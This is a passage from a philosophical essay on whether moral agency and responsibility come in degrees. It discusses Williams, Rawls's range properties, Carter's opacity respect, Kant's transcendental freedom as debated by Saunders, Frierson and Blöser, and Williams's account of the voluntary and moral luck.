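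But Lipshitz thinks moral agency stops varying among normal adults. A 55-year-old who ignored the purse would be no more to blame than Susie, and neither would a genius. It would be very strange for Susie to defend herself by saying she wasn't a genius, but reasonable for the 12-year-old to say he was only twelve. Lipshitz compares moral agency to the marks in an easy exam. Weak students get different marks, but everyone who knows the material well enough gets the top mark, even though some know far more than others.

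The case of the purse may be too easy to show whether differences in intelligence between capable people affect how responsible they are. Lipshitz considers Sherlock, who notices signs of a murder that ordinary people see but can't interpret. If he ignores the signs, he is more to blame than the others are, apparently because he is more intelligent. Lipshitz answers that the others merely have an excuse. If Sherlock explained the signs to them, they would be just as responsible as he is for doing nothing. By contrast, a child who had everything explained to her would still be less responsible than an adult.

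This is a good answer for differences in knowledge. It works less well for differences in self-control, which are closer to what Williams meant by rational control. Lipshitz lists willpower among the abilities moral agency depends on, but the people in the worked cases differ only in age and intelligence. If two sane adults differ greatly in how well they can control their tempers, we can't remove the difference by telling the hot-tempered one that he ought to calm down, because he may already know it. People dispute whether we should blame him less, but if we should, moral agency does vary among normal adults, as Williams said.

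### Rawls's range property

Lipshitz treats moral agency as a range property, the kind of property the threshold view relies on. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates the idea with a circle. A point (x, y) is inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0) if x² + y² is less than 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) is inside because the sum is 0.72, while (0.9, 0.5) is outside because the sum is 1.06. The centre is further from the edge than (0.6, 0.6) is, but both are equally inside the circle.

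Rawls thinks that being a "moral person" works this way. A moral person can have a conception of her own good, which she expresses in a plan of life. She can also have a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls holds that anyone who has them to a certain minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, and he says the minimum isn't at all stringent. He regards greater skill in applying principles of justice as a natural asset like any other, which might make someone a good judge but doesn't entitle her to more liberty.

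This account needs changing before we can use it to decide who is responsible. Rawls defines moral personality as a potential that people ordinarily realise in time, so a baby qualifies. A range property for responsibility would have to consist of abilities a person already has.

Suppose we could score someone's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them from 0 to 100, and that the minimum for moral agency is 40. The table compares three ways of turning this score into a standing as a moral agent, where 1 is full standing.

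| Person | Score | In proportion to the score | With a step at 40 | With a cap at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 42 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.95 |

If standing is proportional to the score, Ana is more than twice the moral agent that Cara is. With a step, Ana and Cara are equal, although their scores differ by 48 points, but Dev, who is only four points behind Cara, isn't a moral agent at all. The cap, which Lipshitz favours, divides each score by 40 and limits the result to 1. It keeps Ana and Cara equal and puts Dev only slightly below them. The cap fits our judgements about children better than a step does, because a child can gain full moral agency gradually instead of overnight.

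All three columns are based on the same evidence. Someone who prefers the step or the cap can agree with Williams that moral agency has an empirical basis and still hold that Ana, Ben and Cara are moral agents to the same degree, but must explain why the differences between them don't matter.

### Opacity respect

The political philosopher Ian Carter has probably done the most to supply an explanation. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, agrees with Williams that a transcendental property can't ground equal status. He thinks the property must be empirical and that people must possess it equally. In his view, a range property meets both conditions, even though it depends on abilities that vary. Being an adult, for example, depends on age, but a woman of 60 isn't more of an adult than a woman of 30. Someone can consider only whether people are adults without denying that some of them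 are older.

Carter thinks that respecting people requires us to attend only to the range property. Once someone is above the minimum, we respect her by not acting on assessments of how rational or self-controlled she is. He calls this opacity respect because we treat her as opaque. An example would be letting adults vote without first ranking them by judgement. Carter adds that societies construct a person's status and ought to make it depend on the range property alone.

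If we applied opacity respect to blame, which is not Carter's subject, we could presumably ask whether a driver's brakes had failed, but not whether she is somewhat less reflective than most adults. This fits how we treat strangers better than how we treat friends. If you know that a friend finds it unusually hard to keep his temper, you may well take that into account when he shouts at you, and doing so isn't obviously disrespectful.

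Other philosophers have criticised opacity respect as a basis for equality. Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, objects that Carter lets us check whether people reach the minimum and then forbids us to look any further, although there might be a second, higher threshold. He also thinks that Carter shows at most that we must treat people as if they were equals, which they might not be. Lipshitz adds that a society could obey the ban on measuring people and still treat them unequally, by drawing lots among several unequal arrangements. Floris points out that we sometimes have to assess people's capacities for their own sake. Adults can't educate a child properly without finding out what she can understand.

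### Is any minimum arbitrary?

Critics ask why any threshold lies where it does, and why differences above it don't count. Floris insists on keeping these questions apart, because the first is about who has the status and the second is about whether those who have it are equal. The first is less serious. Carter and Christiano both reply that a threshold can be vague, as many useful distinctions are. No particular day separates childhood from adulthood, but some people are clearly children and others are clearly adults. Lipshitz also worries that there might be several thresholds and therefore several moral castes, a problem that vagueness doesn't remove.

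Ana's score of 90 raises the second question. Christiano sets out what he calls the continuity argument. If people have their special status because rational capacity is so valuable, then a greater capacity must be more valuable still, and those who have it should have a higher status. He says a real threshold would need a very large change at the threshold and a negligible one beyond it, and he objects that Rawls gives no reason to expect this. People have traditionally thought that God and the angels rank above humans because their reason is so much greater. Anyone who finds this intelligible already accepts that more reason can bring more status.

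Christiano tentatively proposes treating differences above the threshold as differences in talent. He imagines two people who love a Beethoven quartet equally and have had the same education, but one of them hears far more in it because she has a greater rational capacity. If a drug could help the second listener hear as much, it might seem unfair to withhold it from him. Christiano takes this to suggest that we think of the second listener's lesser capacity as bad luck and not as a lower rank. We don't owe a chimpanzee a drug that would make it rational. Christiano thinks that such a drug would replace the chimpanzee with a different kind of being, whereas the listener would remain the same person.

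Floris replies that luck affects how far above the threshold people score, as well as whether they reach it. If it is luck that Ana scores 90 and not 42, it is also luck that Cara scores 42 and not 38. So we can't say that luck is irrelevant in Ana's case and decisive in Cara's. He is also not persuaded that only changes across the threshold turn someone into a different being. He imagines Sara, who can reflect on a wide range of moral considerations and has a detailed plan for her life. If she had been born able to grasp only a few principles and make only simple choices, she would still have been above the minimum, but it is far from clear that she would have been the same person. Floris says that anyone who insists she would have been is relying on a "transcendental conception of the self". If he is right, Christiano risks returning to the kind of metaphysics that range properties were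 supposed to avoid.

Floris nevertheless thinks a range property can work if we can identify a moral attitude that we owe to everyone above the minimum and that requires us to ignore the differences between them. The attitude must be an appropriate response to whatever gives people their status, be basic to what we owe them, and not presuppose that they are equals. Carter's theory has this form, although Floris suspects that opacity respect may not be the right attitude.

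These objections are about worth, and they have less force against a threshold for responsibility. The idea that more of a valuable capacity is more valuable is more natural than the idea that a cleverer person can be blamed more for ignoring a lost purse. A person must be able to meet a demand to be responsible for meeting it, and any ability beyond that may not add to her responsibility. Lipshitz makes a similar suggestion, which would explain why moral agency levels off. But staying calm under prolonged provocation takes much more ability than returning a purse, so there may be no single minimum that makes someone fully responsible for everything she does.

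### Respect for a person's point of view

Williams wrote before Rawls introduced range properties, and he considers only two ways of understanding the claim that people are equal as moral agents. He argues that people are not equal on an empirical interpretation, and that the claim has no solid foundation on a transcendental one. He doesn't try to repair either interpretation. Instead, he asks whether we can still make sense of the respect that Kant thought we owe to everyone, even if its basis is "some way away from the ideas of moral agency".

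Williams's main example is a man who has spent his life trying to build a machine that could not possibly work. Anyone compiling a history of technology would have to class him as a failed inventor and treat his years of effort as irrelevant, but they matter from a human point of view because he is a man who wanted to be a successful inventor. Similarly, we can think of someone merely as a plumber or a junior executive, or as a person who has that job, perhaps proudly or perhaps because she could find nothing else. Williams says we owe each person "an effort at identification", which means trying to see the world, including the label others have put on her, as she sees it.

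Respect must involve more than understanding people's point of view, because people who suffer extreme exploitation sometimes come to see themselves exactly as their exploiters do. If we only had to understand their view, we would find nothing in it to object to. Williams therefore adds that we may not suppress or destroy people's consciousness of what they are doing. He admits that these considerations are vague and inconclusive. They relate to equality because titles and jobs are the most conspicuous carriers of inequality, and he asks us to look behind them, though he doesn't expect us to think equally well of everyone once we do.

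Christiano doubts that understanding another person's point of view gives us any reason to care about her. A swindler may understand his victim's outlook perfectly and use it to cheat her. If someone hates people of another race, we have no reason to promote what matters to him. Christiano concludes that a person's point of view deserves our attention only if she already has worth of her own. He looks for that worth in rationality, where the problem of unequal capacities arises again.

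Williams's final position still has an empirical basis, since it depends on people being conscious and having intentions and purposes. But this position is about how we should treat people, not what makes them answerable for how they treat others. He argues that responsibility varies with rational control without saying what rational control is or how much of it a moral agent needs. He gave a fuller account of responsibility only in later work.

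## Whether Kant's account allows degrees of responsibility

Williams takes it as a plain fact that people can be more or less responsible for what they do. If Kant's theory doesn't allow for this, it is worse than empty, because it is wrong about ordinary cases. Kant wrote passages that support both the view that responsibility comes in degrees and the view that it doesn't.

### The liar and the rescuer

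In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A554–555/B582–583), Kant discusses a man who has told a malicious lie. We can investigate the lie like any other natural event and trace it to the man's temperament, circumstances and past. Kant says that we blame him even if we believe these causes determined the lie. We presuppose that we can set his whole past aside and regard him as having started the series of events entirely by himself. Kant writes that "in the moment when he lies, it is entirely his fault". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observed in 1984 that Kant's theory would let us pass the same judgement on someone who lied because of a profound mental disorder, even if he wasn't vicious and was easily ashamed.

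In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:228), Kant writes that how far we can impute an action to someone depends on the obstacles she had to overcome. Natural obstacles come from our desires and feelings, and the moral obstacle comes from duty. A person who rescues a complete stranger at considerable sacrifice deserves great credit, because her own interests stood in the way and duty did not strictly demand so much. Wrongdoing is worse when the duty was strong and little stood in the way of fulfilling it. Kant adds that it matters whether someone acted in agitation or after cool deliberation. If one man breaks his neighbour's window just after learning that the neighbour poisoned his dog, and another breaks his neighbour's window after planning it for a week out of envy, we should blame the second man more.

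These passages don't flatly contradict each other. A fault can be entirely one person's and still be slight, as when the only person responsible for watering the office plants forgets. Perhaps Kant means that nothing else shares the blame for the lie, and leaves open how much blame there is. But he says the lie is entirely the man's fault because reason is fully free "regardless of all empirical conditions of the deed". Rage is also an empirical condition, so if such conditions don't affect the liar's fault, it is unclear why rage should affect the window-breaker's.

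In a footnote a few pages before the lie (A551/B579), Kant says that the real merit or guilt of actions, even our own, is "completely unknown to us", and that we can judge only a person's empirical character, the observable pattern in her conduct. He says nobody can judge an action with perfect justice, because nobody can discover how much of it comes from free will and how much from nature or a fortunate temperament. The phrase "how much" suggests that an action can owe more or less to freedom, which is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the liar. Kant also concedes a good deal to Williams here, since the footnote implies that in practice we judge people on observable evidence, but he differs in thinking that such judgements may miss what someone really deserves.

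### Two chicken thieves

Saunders argues in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* that Kant's theory of freedom prevents him from justifying his claim in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that responsibility comes in degrees. Suppose two people each steal a chicken. Other things being equal, they are equally responsible. But if somebody drugged one of them beforehand, she is less responsible, and how much less depends on how much control she lost over her actions.

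Children raise the same problem. If three children aged 11, 14 and 17 each steal a chicken, the oldest is the most responsible and the youngest the least. Saunders also considers someone with a mental illness who might have agency while she takes her medication and lose it when she stops. A single clear case of someone gaining, losing or having less agency is enough to create a problem for Kant's account, so Saunders doesn't need to decide borderline cases.

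Part of the trouble is metaphysical, because it is unclear how anything in the world of experience could make a person less free. Kant describes a person's intelligible character as outside time, so nothing in it begins, ceases or changes, and nothing we observe about the person affects it. A drug takes effect at a particular time, so although it can change how the thief walks and talks, it seems unable to affect the thief's intelligible character.

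The remaining problem is epistemic. Even if the drug could somehow reduce the thief's freedom, it is unclear how we would know, because on Kant's view everything we observe about either thief, including one's steady hands and the other's slurred speech, follows from earlier causes. Kant could reply that freedom is inscrutable, so we shouldn't expect to understand how it connects with the world of experience. Saunders grants that this might deal with the metaphysical problem, but it makes the epistemic one worse. A juror can't give a drugged thief a lighter verdict based on something nobody could detect.

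Saunders agrees with Kant that responsibility requires transcendental freedom. He isn't a compatibilist, so a Kantian can't answer him merely by repeating that a turnspit's freedom isn't enough for responsibility. He objects only to Kant's placing transcendental freedom outside experience. He would prefer to widen our conception of nature to make room for it, although he doesn't work out how.

### Empirical markers of freedom

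One way to solve the epistemic problem is to find observable signs of a freedom that we can't observe. In *Kant's Empirical Psychology* (2014), the Kant scholar Patrick Frierson suggested that we may hold someone responsible if we can trace her action back through her desires to thoughts in her understanding. We check whether her higher cognitive faculties work properly, as they normally do in a sober adult but may not in a heavily drugged thief. Frierson calls such facts markers, by which he means partial representations of something that we can't represent as a whole.

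Frierson concedes, however, that these markers are neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. They aren't sufficient because a mind that works properly is still part of nature, while Kant defines transcendental freedom as independence from nature. They aren't necessary because Kant's theory lets us ascribe an intelligible character to any object. A stone has no understanding, but no observation could rule out that something free is the ground of its behavior.

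Frierson starts from common-sense judgements about who is responsible to decide which markers to use. Saunders objects that Kant needed to justify these very judgements. He accepts that we can tell responsible people from others, but doubts that we could do so if Kant were right about experience. His objection seems sound, because we can't use common sense to check whether healthy faculties accompany transcendental freedom, and a doctor couldn't check this either. Common-sense judgements show only which people we already hold responsible.

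### The practical standpoint

Saunders argues that we still need markers on Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant. On her reading, freedom belongs to the practical standpoint, the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Scientists find only causes, but we aren't doing science when we hold people responsible. Saunders objects that we treat a rational adult differently from a toddler, and we can't tell which is which from the practical standpoint. We have to know that someone occupies that standpoint before we can treat her as occupying it, and on Kant's view of experience, we can't learn this by observing her.

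Korsgaard recognises a related difficulty. When we excuse someone, we both explain what she did and assess it, but the doctrine of two standpoints seems to separate the two. Korsgaard suggests that even when we explain an action, we can regard moral thoughts and aspirations as among its causes. Saunders answers that the practical standpoint lets me think of myself as independent of the world of experience, but doesn't give me a new way of experiencing other people.

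This reply may be too strict. Kant lets us explain people's conduct by their thoughts, and a thought about what is right can help explain an action just as other thoughts can. But if we use a person's moral thoughts to decide how responsible she is, we are using them as markers of freedom, so Korsgaard faces Frierson's problem.

She also appeals to Kant's advice to throw a "veil of philanthropy" over other people's faults, which means softening our judgements and keeping them to ourselves. Saunders thinks this is good advice but doesn't solve the problem. We could follow it by being equally gentle with the drugged thief and the sober one, which wouldn't explain why one deserves less blame.

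### Accountability and blame

In *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant's Practical Philosophy* (2015), Claudia Blöser makes a more promising proposal, which distinguishes accountability from praise- and blameworthiness. Someone is accountable if she is a person, in Kant's sense of a subject to whom we can impute actions. Blöser accepts that accountability is all or nothing, because transcendental freedom is. But an accountable person can deserve more or less praise or blame for a particular action.

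Blöser builds on the passage about obstacles in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. She takes the natural obstacles to be our inclinations, which vary in strength. Someone with a strong inclination to do wrong has more to overcome than someone who can deliberate coolly, and so deserves less blame for giving in. Blöser argues that even free people always have to cope with the influence of circumstances, because they exercise a non-empirical capacity in the empirical world. If an influence doesn't completely undermine a person's power of reason, the action is still hers, but the influence may partly excuse her.

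Saunders doubts that Kant can accept degrees of responsibility. If the liar in Kant's example used his transcendental freedom when he lied, his upbringing didn't determine what he did, so it is hard to see how it could reduce his fault. His upbringing might have made it harder for him to use his freedom at all, but once he used it he was fully free. Saunders adds that we never observe other people's sense of duty resisting their desires. We may each be aware of such a struggle in ourselves, through what Kant calls the fact of reason, but we can't learn anything about other people from that awareness.

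Neither objection seems decisive. Suppose two climbers are both free to go on or turn back, and one of them faces a much steeper slope. We can admire her more for going on without supposing that the slope made her less free. Similarly, we could blame someone less for giving in to a stronger temptation without supposing that it made her less free. Kant says that sensuous motives affect the human will without compelling it, and this is roughly what Blöser needs. We can also estimate the strength of a temptation without observing an inner struggle, since it is often enough to know how hungry a thief was or how much of a drug somebody gave her.

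It remains unclear why a strong desire should be an obstacle to a free will. A steep slope is an obstacle because climbers get tired, but Kant says that a person's intelligible character is free from all influence of the senses, so it presumably doesn't get tired. *Kant on self-control* (Vujošević, 2024) discusses a passage that may help, where Kant says that the capacity to overcome sensible impulses counts as strength when someone has acquired it. Everyone could then have the same capacity while some people had developed more strength. But acquired strength looks like part of a person's empirical character, and we might also blame a weak person for not having acquired more of it.

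Blöser has more difficulty with accountability. She acknowledges a serious objection to treating it as all or nothing, which is that children develop the abilities of a responsible agent gradually. She suggests that we may regard someone as transcendentally free once they reach a certain threshold of empirical freedom. Accountability would then resemble a range property. She finds this plausible partly because we don't want others to be able to question our status as persons easily. Saunders replies that we can be slow to question people's status without making it all or nothing. We already distinguish children from adults and make allowances for people with diminished agency, yet we don't constantly challenge anyone's status as a person.

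Blöser also says that no empirical account can explain how a child becomes a full person. Saunders thinks this exaggerates the mystery, since we know that children need education and the right capacities. He also asks why crossing the threshold should be any reason to think that someone is transcendentally free. On Kant's view, natural causes explain people's actions as completely above the threshold as below it. Blöser could say that we simply adopt the threshold as a rule for how to treat people. But we would still have to explain why this rule is better than another, which is hard to do without mentioning what people above the threshold can understand and control.

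### What a thief is responsible for

Frierson (2018), in *Another Look at Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, answers Saunders by asking what we hold a wrongdoer responsible for. A friend who dyes her hair bright orange is responsible for treating her attraction to the color as a good enough reason, but not for the attraction itself or the range of dyes on sale. Frierson argues that we likewise hold a thief morally responsible for the principle she acted on, and above all for whether she puts self-love before duty. How she acts on that principle on a particular night also depends on her circumstances.

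In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant describes three grades of evil. A frail person commits herself to doing right but doesn't follow through. An impure person does her duty only when other motives support it. A depraved person consistently ranks self-love above the moral law. For example, a depraved thief might plan for days to steal a chicken, while a frail one takes it because he is starving or his friends have goaded him. Both are fully responsible, but for different failings.

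Frierson imagines catching Manny, an excellent neighbour, climbing out of the chicken coop with a chicken. Manny gives it back at once, sobs, and admits he has been drinking with another neighbour who is always in trouble. Frierson thinks this is probably a mild case of frailty. Manny is responsible for not being committed enough to doing right, but he isn't responsible for his companion's character and is only indirectly responsible for what the alcohol did to his desires.

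Saunders had already objected that the three grades allow for no differences within each grade, and that we could never tell which grade a person's wrongdoing belonged to. Frierson has a good answer to the first objection. Someone who gives in under torture is less frail than someone who gives in to a slight inclination, and someone who would neglect a duty to save his life is less depraved than someone who would do it for an extra packet of sweetener.

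Frierson answers the other objection by arguing that we often have reasonably good evidence about whether someone acted from weakness. If a man resolves every night to get up earlier and never does, he is probably frail. If a company's owner spends decades deceiving customers about the safety of its products, destroying the evidence and laundering the profits, weakness is an implausible explanation. Frierson accepts that we can't be certain, since Manny's tears might be a clever way to avoid punishment. But he sees this uncertainty as part of the human condition, and he thinks Saunders overestimates how well anyone can make such judgements.

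This answer treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. If we suspect that Manny is pretending, we can watch what he does over the next few years and correct our view of his habits. But Frierson also asks us to infer what kind of free character underlies those habits, and nothing Manny does could show that this inference was wrong.

Frierson also identifies behaviour for which people aren't directly responsible at all. His main examples are what Kant calls affects, such as a burst of uncontrollable anger, or shock that leaves a parent frozen while a child drowns. Kant also holds that children younger than about eight to ten aren't yet aware that the moral law binds them. Frierson says we don't ascribe such behaviour to a free intelligible character, just as we don't ascribe someone's heartbeat to it. A Kantian can therefore say that the sleepwalker who turned off the heating may have the whole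 capacity for free willing, but that what he did that night wasn't his deed.

Frierson says that we decide which behaviour to ascribe to a free character by first judging whether the person is responsible. For example, we judge that a toddler isn't responsible and conclude that her behaviour doesn't express a free will. He defends this order by pointing out that Kant also infers our freedom from our moral obligations, not the reverse. Kant's metaphysics describes a world in which holding people responsible would make sense, which shows that the practice could be justified but doesn't prove that it is correct. Frierson says that if Saunders wants that kind of proof, "he's not going to get it from Kant's philosophy".

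### What judgements of degree are for

Frierson also questions whether we need to judge degrees of responsibility as often as Saunders supposes. Kant's ethics mainly addresses someone deciding what to do. If a drugged woman tells herself that she may as well take the chicken, since she isn't wholly responsible, she is making an excuse that no moral theory should support. Kant thought people were far too ready to excuse themselves, and he said little about how to judge others' actions.

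Frierson therefore suggests that we assess judgements about degrees of responsibility by the practical purposes they serve, though he admits that this idea isn't particularly well grounded in Kant. Such judgements might help us decide how much to punish or blame someone, how much remorse she should feel, or whether to forgive her. They might also give people hope of becoming better or help them improve. He argues that most of these purposes don't require a precise measure of responsibility, or even an accurate one. How much to praise someone depends on how much we want to encourage what she did. A person who ruins a borrowed book owes its owner a new one whether she was careless or malicious. Even if a chip in her brain made her do it, she should try to make up for the harm.

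Frierson recommends that we judge other people less when they do wrong and forgive them more readily. He thinks forgiving a person respects her dignity and freedom better than excusing her does, because it doesn't deny that the action was hers. In comments on a draft, Saunders asked why we couldn't both judge accurately and soften our blame. Frierson replied that in practice we usually can't do both, because working out exactly how responsible people are means spending more time judging them. Those who do this a lot tend to become misanthropic, or else have to find excuses for everyone.

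This is sensible advice about how to treat a neighbour, but we can't use it to determine who is a moral agent. We praise dogs to encourage good behaviour without concluding that they have duties. Forgiveness applies more narrowly. Frierson says that, strictly speaking, we can't forgive a child for a wrong she wasn't responsible for. So we have to know whether someone was responsible before we can forgive her, though not how responsible she was.

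### Degrees of blame without degrees of agency

A Kantian can therefore allow degrees of blame, at least if she can explain how desires are obstacles to a free will. She can also account for many ordinary excuses without measuring anyone's freedom. Some Kantians hold that a person has an excuse when her action doesn't show a lack of good will. A guest who breaks a vase because somebody pushed her shows no such lack, and neither does someone who makes an innocent mistake. This supports Lipshitz's point that a difference in blame doesn't always indicate a difference in moral agency.

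Exemptions are harder for a Kantian to explain. To exempt a toddler, or to decide whether a drug bypassed a thief's deliberation or only made it harder, we need observable signs of whether someone is an agent. By Frierson's own account, no such sign is necessary or sufficient for transcendental freedom. In practice, we use common sense and judge people by how they behave and what they seem to understand. Williams would say that the unobservable capacity therefore serves no purpose. A Kantian can answer that it still explains what we are claiming when we blame someone, even if it doesn't help us decide whom to blame.

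Common sense works well enough for judging responsibility when people agree, but Frierson argued in 2012, and still thinks, that Kant's philosophy needs a further account of how to decide between competing common-sense views. If two people disagree about whether a particular nine-year-old is a moral agent, Kant's metaphysics is consistent with either answer. To settle the question, they would have to find out what the child understands and how well he can control himself.

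## Williams on cause, intention, state of mind and response

Williams returned to responsibility in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), a study of ancient Greek ethics based on lectures he gave at Berkeley in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he wanted to distinguish what we think about ethics from "what we think that we think". For example, we may think that we hold people responsible only for what they meant to do, when in practice we often hold them responsible for more. He argues against scholars he calls progressivists, who believe that the early Greeks had a primitive notion of responsibility and that we have since acquired a better one.

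### Four elements

In the third chapter, Williams argues that people everywhere build their ideas of responsibility from the same four elements. Someone has caused something bad. She either intended it or didn't. She was in a normal state of mind or an unusual one, such as a frenzy. And she owes some response, such as an apology, a payment or a punishment. Williams is writing about human beings, so applying these elements to a machine goes beyond what he says.

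Cause comes first, because the other questions arise only once somebody has brought something about. Even the people who drive out a scapegoat don't think it is responsible, since they know it is a substitute for whoever is responsible. The law does sometimes make an employer liable for what her staff did against her wishes. Williams explains this as a liability she took on in advance by going into that kind of business.

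Williams takes his examples of intention and state of mind from Homer. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hides weapons in a storeroom to keep them from the men who have taken over his father's house. The men get the weapons anyway, and his father, Odysseus, angrily wonders who opened the storeroom. Telemachus admits that he left the door ajar by mistake. Homer has no word for intention, but as Queloz points out in *A Shelter from Luck* (2022), Telemachus plainly distinguishes what he meant to do from what he didn't. The difference mattered a great deal to Odysseus, because leaving the door open on purpose would have made his son an enemy.

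In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon takes a captive woman, Briseis, from Achilles. He can't say he did it by accident, but he later explains that the gods had clouded his wits. He dissociates himself from the act by appealing to his state of mind. Yet he accepts that he still has to make amends to Achilles, as the Bryn Mawr Classical Review notes.

Oedipus kills a man on the road without knowing that the man is his father, Laius. Years later, when Oedipus is king of Thebes, a plague strikes the city, and the oracle blames the unpunished killing. Many Greeks believed that killing a human being, even by accident, caused a pollution, or *miasma*, which could afflict a whole city until somebody killed or banished the killer. If killing does cause pollution, it makes sense that accidental killings would too, since a poison also works whether or not anyone meant to give it. But Oedipus still distinguishes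 what he did from what he meant to do. As an old man, he says he was not to blame for what he did, because he didn't intend it and because it was fated anyway.

A set of practice speeches for the Athenian courts, ascribed to Antiphon, shows how one element can affect the others. A young man is practising the javelin when a boy runs into its path and is killed. Both sides agree it was an accident. The young man's side argues that the boy caused his own death, because the other throwers hit nobody, so the boy's running must explain what happened. The boy's father could have replied that other people ran without being hit, but he argues instead that the two of them caused the death together, and that his son has already suffered his share of the penalty by dying.

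This way of discussing an accident seems strange to a modern reader. Williams attributes it to the belief in pollution, which had already fixed the response. Whoever caused the death had to die or go into exile, so people could argue only about who caused it. We can respond more mildly, or not at all, so we put less weight on cause.

Williams thinks we still argue like this when somebody needs compensation. He describes an American case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train. The passenger dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman at the other end of the platform. She sued the railway, although nobody thought the guard had meant to hurt her. The example is slightly awkward because she lost. Most of the judges held that the guard had no reason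 to foresee any danger to her, so questions of causation didn't arise. But a driver who carelessly scratches a car usually owes more if the car is a valuable antique, and which car she scratches is a matter of luck.

Williams concludes that there is no single correct way to combine the four elements. He thinks we give intention more weight in criminal law than the Greeks did because we have given the modern state enormous powers to punish, and we want it to use them only against people who have put themselves at risk by what they intentionally do. He sees this as a political ideal about how much control people should have over their lives, rather than a discovery about what responsibility really is.

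### The voluntary

Williams builds the idea of the voluntary from intention and state of mind. Roughly, someone does a thing voluntarily if it is an intentional aspect of an action done in a normal state of mind. He refers to aspects because one action can have several, and some may be unintentional. Telemachus, for example, went into the storeroom voluntarily but didn't voluntarily leave the door ajar.

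Williams calls this idea "essentially superficial". Suppose a man plans for weeks to burn down his house for the insurance money, then does it while awake and sober. On the superficial idea, these facts establish that he did it voluntarily. Someone with a deeper idea would still ask whether the act began in a part of him that nothing else had shaped, because his greed might have come from an upbringing he didn't choose. Kant's transcendental freedom is a deeper idea of this kind.

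A well-known experiment by Benjamin Libet shows how a deeper idea of voluntary action can affect what people count as evidence. Libet asked people to flick their wrists whenever they felt like it and to note when they decided to. The electrical activity in the brain that led up to the movement began before the moment they reported. Some readers concluded that the movements weren't voluntary. But the participants were awake and meant to flick their wrists, so the conclusion follows only if a voluntary movement has to begin in a will separate from the brain.

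Williams thinks free will is a problem only for people who suppose that the idea of the voluntary can be deepened, just as evil is a philosophical problem only for people who expect the world to be good. He also thinks we can come to doubt whether people act voluntarily without any theory about the universe. If we keep asking exactly what someone intended, or whether he could have controlled himself at that moment, we soon stop finding answers.

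Queloz argues that the superficiality of the idea is an advantage. It helps us know what to expect from people, because we usually learn more about someone's plans and character from what she does on purpose and in her right mind than from what she does by accident or in a delirium. It also makes blame fairer. Much of what follows from an action depends on luck, so by concentrating on what a person did voluntarily, we blame her mostly for what was as much under her control as anything ever is. Finally, Queloz draws on H. L. A. Hart to argue that it protects her freedom, because if the state could punish people for whatever they happened to bring about, nobody could plan her life to stay out of prison.

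Queloz changes Williams's idea of voluntariness slightly because he wants it to serve fairness and freedom. Williams would say that a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint does so voluntarily, since she thinks about it and decides to. He treats coercion as a separate subject. Queloz prefers to say that coerced acts aren't voluntary. The disagreement matters little in practice, because Williams can still excuse the cashier, but it shows that even the superficial idea of voluntariness depends partly on what we want to use it for.

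The superficial idea also allows for degrees. Someone who is tired, angry or slightly drunk is in a more or less normal state of mind, and what she does may be more or less voluntary. On the deeper idea, an act is voluntary only if the will behind it is entirely independent of luck. No human act seems to pass this test, so the arsonist's act would be no more voluntary than a sleepwalker's. An idea that applies to no act can't help us decide whom to blame. Queloz finds the same objection in Williams's 1962 claim that moral agency must have an empirical basis.

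A sceptic could answer that this proves only that the superficial idea is convenient. If people deserve blame only for acts entirely independent of luck, and there are no such acts, then nobody deserves blame, however useful it is to blame people. Queloz replies that Williams and the sceptic agree about the facts, since both think luck affects everything we do. But Williams gives up the sceptic's demanding standard instead of giving up blame. Queloz compares the sceptic to an atheist who thinks that if God doesn't exist, everything is permitted. The comparison makes scepticism look less inevitable, but it gives us no reason to distrust the demanding standard itself.

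### A shelter from luck

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams criticises what he calls the morality system, a particular way of thinking about ethics that gives a central place to obligation and to blame for voluntarily failing in one's obligations. He thinks that it is part of almost everyone's outlook and that Kant expressed it most purely.

Queloz explains the system as an attempt to satisfy a wish for one kind of worth that luck can't affect. Health, talent and loving parents are unequally distributed, and nobody earned them, so such worth would be a comfort. To offer that comfort, it must matter more than any other kind, or the lucky would still be better off overall. Its demands must apply to everyone, whatever they happen to want. It must lie in trying rather than in results, because even a well-meant act can turn out badly. But people also differ in how well their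 temperament and upbringing have prepared them to try. Moral worth must therefore depend on a will that nothing in a person's history has shaped, and blame must depend only on how the person uses that will.

Kant's good will and intelligible character are easy to recognise in this ideal. Williams finds it moving but thinks it rests on an illusion, because a self with no character or attachments would have no basis for choosing one thing over another.

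Williams also thinks the illusion does harm after people stop believing in it. They may still assume that only a will untouched by luck could be free, and conclude that there is no real difference between changing someone's mind with an argument and forcing her to comply. He remarks that the difference between listening and being hit may vanish in a seminar, but reappears when somebody hits you.

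This explanation of where the demanding standard comes from doesn't refute it. People may believe something partly because they want it to be true and still be right. Kant would say that he inferred freedom from the moral law, not from a wish that life were fair. So Williams also needs independent reasons for doubting that anyone has an unconditioned will, such as the difficulty of understanding how a man could choose his own character outside time. If we already have those reasons, Williams's history helps by explaining why the standard can seem compelling even though nobody could meet it.

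### The lorry driver

In "Moral Luck" (1976), Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about the accident regrets it, but the driver regrets it in a way that nobody else can, because he was the one who killed the child. Williams calls this agent-regret. A person can feel it only about something she did or took part in, and it often comes with a wish to make amends, even when that is impossible.

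The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame. But Williams observes that we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily and thought no more about it. If agent-regret were simply a mistake about who was at fault, we ought to admire him for avoiding it.

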